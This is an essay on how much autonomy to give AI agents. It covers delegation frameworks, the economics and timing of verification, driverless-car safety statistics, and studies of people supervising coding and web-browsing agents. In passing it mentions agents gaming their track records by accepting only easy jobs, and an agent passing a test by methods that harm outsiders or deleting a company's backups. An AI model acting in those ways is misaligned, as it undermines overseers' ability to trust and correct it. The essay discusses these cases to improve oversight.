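A general can let a platoon decide how to take a hill because he will find out whether it succeeded, and because the officer on the spot usually knows more about how to do it. Both reasons can apply to an AI system that is better than its overseers at finding proofs. They are weaker when the overseer also cares about the method. Armies have laws of war because it also matters how the hill is taken. Similarly, Claude Mythos 5 could pass its cybersecurity test by retrieving the right data even if its methods affected outsiders.

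A visible outcome may also have causes other than the worker. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* (2020) takes this into account in classifying more than 20,000 objectives that US federal agencies set between 2000 and 2012. It counts an objective as observable only if success can be traced to the agency's own work, which excludes objectives that also depend on other people or the economy. By this standard, many outcomes that anyone can measure would be poor grounds for trusting whoever was in charge.

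Managers should not assume that measuring results lets them stop watching how employees work. In *Organizational Control*, Ouchi and Maguire (1975) studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that watching behavior and measuring output do not substitute for each other.

### Google DeepMind's framework for delegation

In February 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind proposed rules for handing work to AI agents, including work that one agent passes to another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect who does it and on what terms. These three matter most for autonomy:

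- Verifiability: how hard and costly it is to check the result.
- Reversibility: how far someone can undo the effects.
- Criticality: how bad the consequences of failure would be.

Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is reversible, but sending the email is not, and deleting the database may not be. Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permission to do routine, low-stakes work with reversible effects. In a hospital or a power network, they would give it access only for the immediate task, and sometimes only after a person approved. If an agent failed at something reversible, the system could give the job to another agent, but if the failure was irreversible and critical, the system would have to stop or call a person.

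Agents could earn more freedom by building a good record, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could game this by accepting only easy jobs. For long chains of delegation, they also propose that an agent passing on part of a task should pass on only the access that part needs. At certain points in the chain, an agent would have to either accept full responsibility for everything done further down or stop and ask the person for fresh authority.

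The most ambitious part of the framework is called contract-first decomposition. Before delegating a task whose result is too subjective, costly or complicated to check, the system should keep dividing the task until each part suits an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to close a road to cars. The system could divide the work into counting traffic, estimating costs and finding the relevant laws. The city could check the counts against its own records, rerun the arithmetic and look up the laws. But the city could confirm all of this and still not know whether to close the road, because the decision also depends on how much residents value cleaner air and on whether the analysis left out something important, such as where the traffic would go instead. Dividing the question further would not let the city check either point.

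Decomposition is still useful despite this objection, because the city would have less to worry about and its council could concentrate on the part that needs judgment. Tomašev and colleagues want people to specify what counts as good when success is a matter of preference. But a rule that forbids delegation without a precise check would exclude most policy advice, and under a looser rule, people would be tempted to replace the question they care about with one they can check.

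One of the checks that Tomašev and colleagues propose is also weaker than it looks. Several agents would judge a result, and those that gave the majority answer would share a payment. This rewards agents for predicting each other's answers, including any mistakes that similar models share. The researchers recognize that relying on a few models is dangerous, but the payment scheme does nothing to reduce that danger.

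Tomašev and colleagues designed the framework but report no trial of it. They accept that for small, predictable tasks, the time and computing power needed for its auctions, contracts and certificates could outweigh the value of the work.

### When work is cheap to do and expensive to check

An economic model published the same month considers what companies will do if such checks cost too much. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. In the simpler version of their model, these costs are

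*c*_A = *i* / *K*

*c*_H = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *i* is how hard the task is to automate, *K* is the amount of computing power, *w* is the price of a person's time, *t* is how long it takes for the truth about the result to emerge, and *S* is the person's experience. Companies automate a task if *c*_A is less than *w*. They can afford to verify it if *c*_H is less than *B*, the most they are willing to spend on checking. This gives four zones, to which the table adds some possible examples.

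| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Fixing a bug in well-tested software |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Choosing investments that mature in ten years |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Negotiating a peace treaty |

More computing power moves tasks into the two zones where automation is cheap, but it does not make them easier to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect many of these tasks to end up in the Runaway Risk Zone, because a company that deploys unverified AI keeps the profit while other people bear much of the risk.

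They also expect verification to become harder as people lose practice. Experience grows through routine work and deliberate training and fades at some rate *d*, so it settles at

*S* = (routine work + training) / *d*

Suppose that people spend 0.5 of their time on routine work and 0.1 on training, and *d* is 0.1. Experience settles at 6. If AI reduces routine work to 0.1 of their time, experience falls to 2. Verification then costs three times as much, and the longest delay a company can accept falls to a third of what it was.

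Automation could plausibly remove the jobs in which people learn to recognize mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues share this concern and suggest occasionally giving people tasks that AI could do, to keep their skills up. But the formula for the cost of verification is doubtful, because a result can be slow to arrive and still be quick to check. A forecast of next year's inflation takes a year to resolve, but looking up the answer then takes a minute. Catalini and colleagues reply, in effect, that somebody is liable for an undetected error during the whole delay, which makes sense for an investment but not for every slow result. Experience can't always shorten the delay either, since even an experienced doctor has to wait ten years for a ten-year trial to finish.

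The claim that human time will limit verification is partly true by definition. Once people turn a check into something measurable, such as a unit test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution. What they still call verification is the part nobody has automated, so it naturally looks scarce. In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean already do most of this work. The model is more convincing for work such as long-term investment, where nobody has found an equivalent. Catalini and colleagues are right to warn that having AI verify AI may lower the apparent cost of verification without removing errors the systems share.

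### What a check is worth

The amount worth spending on a check should depend on the task. Let *q* be the chance that a piece of work is right, *m* the chance that the check misses an error, *H* the harm an error would do, and *R* the cost of redoing the work. With no check, the expected harm is (1 − *q*)*H*. A check before the work takes effect catches a share 1 − *m* of the errors, and each one then costs *R* instead of *H*. The check is therefore worth up to

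(1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)(*H* − *R*)

If *q* is 0.9, *m* is 0.2, *H* is 1,000 and *R* is 50, this comes to 0.1 × 0.8 × 950 = 76. An overseer should make the check only if it costs less than 76.

When a check happens matters as much as how good it is. Suppose an overseer could also check the work after it took effect, when the harm already done and the cleanup would total 300.

| When the check happens | Cost of an error once caught | Value of the check |
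|---|---|---|
| Before the effect | 50 | 76 |
| After an effect that someone can undo | 350 | 52 |
| After an irreversible effect | The full harm has already happened | 0 |

A check made after an action has caused irreversible harm can't prevent that harm, however accurate the check is. It may still be worth making, because the overseer can learn from the mistake and compensate anyone harmed. But it can't justify letting the system take that action unsupervised. Slow physical results often arrive too late to prevent such harm. For the tasks that Griffin calls unsafe to verify, the most informative check is the dangerous act itself, so the overseer can't run that check before the act.

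The formula also shows when an overseer can stop checking each piece of work. If a check costs 20 and the other numbers stay the same, it is worthwhile only while *q* is below about 97.4%. If an error would do harm of 100,000 instead of 1,000, that threshold rises to about 99.97%. It may therefore make sense to give an AI system freedom in one job and supervise it closely in another, even if it is equally reliable in both.

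A proof checker, which is at the top of Ding and colleagues' ranking, has an *m* close to zero. Software tests have an *m* of about 0.43, because they accept an estimated 43% of unacceptable fixes, as noted earlier. With that *m*, the check in the example would be worth 54 instead of 76.

The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the check also rejects 5% of correct work, the overseer wastes 0.9 × 0.05 × 50 = 2.25 on redoing it, which leaves a value of just under 74. It also assumes that the second attempt succeeds. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, allow for failure here in a similar model of a worker who can do a task, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and verify the result. If *p* is the chance that the redone work is right, the check is worth

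(1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)(*pH* − *R*)

With *p* at 0.75, the value falls from 76 to 56.

Huang and colleagues focus mainly on who bears the harm from an error. Suppose that a check costs 20 and an error would cost the company 1,000 but harm the worker by only 100, perhaps in lost reputation. In the original example, the company would gain 56 from the check after paying for it. For the worker, the check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × (100 − 50) = 4, which is less than the 20 it costs, so even a diligent worker who doesn't trust AI too much would skip it. A company that wants people to check AI systems' work therefore has to pay them for checking, or at least avoid judging them only on how much they finish.

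The model also predicts sudden changes in behavior. A worker delegates every task of a given kind if delegating is worth even slightly more to them than doing the work, and none if it is worth slightly less. A small improvement in the AI system can therefore move someone from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, sometimes without any verification. Real people are probably less consistent, but managers should not expect reliance on AI to grow in proportion to its quality.

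### Harms too rare to count

The decision rule is only as good as the estimate of *q*, and for rare, serious harms that estimate may be almost worthless. Driverless cars are the best-studied example. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same rate, the chance that it would drive *N* miles without a death is

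(1 − 0.0000000109)ᴺ

To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, testers need this chance to be 5% or less. That requires

*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years.

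Less serious events are more common and so take less driving to measure.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without such an event that would be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Fleets have since driven far enough to provide considerable evidence about injuries. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Crashes that caused serious injury or worse were about 85% less common than for human drivers in the same areas, although there were too few such crashes for a precise estimate. The researchers work for Waymo, but they took its crash data from reports that the company must file with the US government.

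Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025. Human drivers average about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of covering it without a death. The fleet has driven much farther since then, but Waymo keeps changing its software, so people have to judge how much of the old record applies to the new version.

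A good average can also hide a particular fault. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. That December, Waymo recalled the software, which ran on every car in its fleet. Nobody had been hurt, so the injury figures would not have shown the fault.

Small car crashes and fatal ones have many causes in common, so a driverless car that rarely hits anything will probably rarely kill anyone. For many AI agents, minor errors are a worse guide to disasters. An agent's typing errors, for example, may not help predict whether it would ever delete a company's backups. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a disaster, an overseer can be 95% confident only that disasters happen in no more than about one task in 1,000. If a disaster would cost a million dollars, the expected loss could still be as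 high as $1,000 per task. Even if overseers can't reduce that uncertainty, they can limit the harm, for instance by giving the agent no access to the backups.

### How people supervise agents in practice

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Programming suits this approach because tests run quickly and programmers can restore an earlier version of the code.

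Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified only 0.8% of their actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even at that rate, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones. The 0.8% figure is rough because Claude didn't see the full context of each action.

Supervising an AI agent works only if people notice its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three small studies of people supervising a web-browsing agent (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In one study, 12 employees of a large technology company each gave the agent three tasks at once. Although they could edit its plan, take over the browser and read a record of its steps, the final result was wrong in 16 of the 31 completed attempts.

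The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

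The researchers then tried three kinds of summary in another 12 sessions. People recognized a wrong answer 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the figures are only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed that the agent had taken sensible steps, but made it easy to miss that it had done one of them badly.

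In the last study, again with 12 people, a new display based on the list of requirements helped them find errors faster. It did not meaningfully change how often they judged the answer correctly, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The groups were small, and at least some runs used GPT-4o, now an old model. A newer agent would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to notice.

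Developers also publish more about recording agents' actions than about stopping them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Forty clearly described how the agent used its tools, and 37 clearly described how the system monitored it. Only six made clear where someone could intervene before an action, four made clear whether the checker was independent of the agent, and two made clear how to recover from a mistake. The sample was not meant to be representative, and companies may have safeguards they don't describe. Still, if an agent makes a mistaken payment that can't be reversed, a detailed record only lets someone find the mistake afterward.

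### Approving steps that nobody can judge

The value of having a person approve every step depends on whether that person can recognize a bad one. If a reviewer misses 95% of errors, the check in the earlier example is worth 0.1 × 0.05 × 950 = 4.75, which hardly justifies reading the request. Apollo's controllers could supervise each step because they knew what every reading should be. A manager who approves an agent's database commands without understanding them lacks that knowledge, even if both arrangements look like close supervision.

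Frequent approval requests can also make a capable reviewer less accurate. Suppose that an agent takes 50 steps, only one of which could do serious harm. A reviewer who sees only that step misses an error in it 20% of the time. A reviewer who has to approve all 50 gets tired and misses it 70% of the time, so the review is worth less than half as much despite 50 times as many interruptions. These miss rates are invented, but Tomašev and colleagues warn, as do Shi and DiFranzo, that people who face constant requests start to approve them without thinking.

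Asking a person to approve a step can help even when they can't tell whether it is technically correct. Someone who can't read a database command may still know that an agent assigned to tidy a mailing list shouldn't delete customer records. The request has to state the consequence in plain words and arrive before the command runs. The person then decides whether to permit the action, which is often easier than judging whether the agent has done it well.

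When nobody can judge the steps, developers can often make them reversible instead. An agent that works on a copy of a database can take every step without asking for approval. The owner then only has to decide whether to replace the original with the new version, and can keep the original in case that was a mistake. Payments and messages to customers can't be tried on a copy first, so an agent should prepare them and leave the sending to someone who can tell whether they are right.
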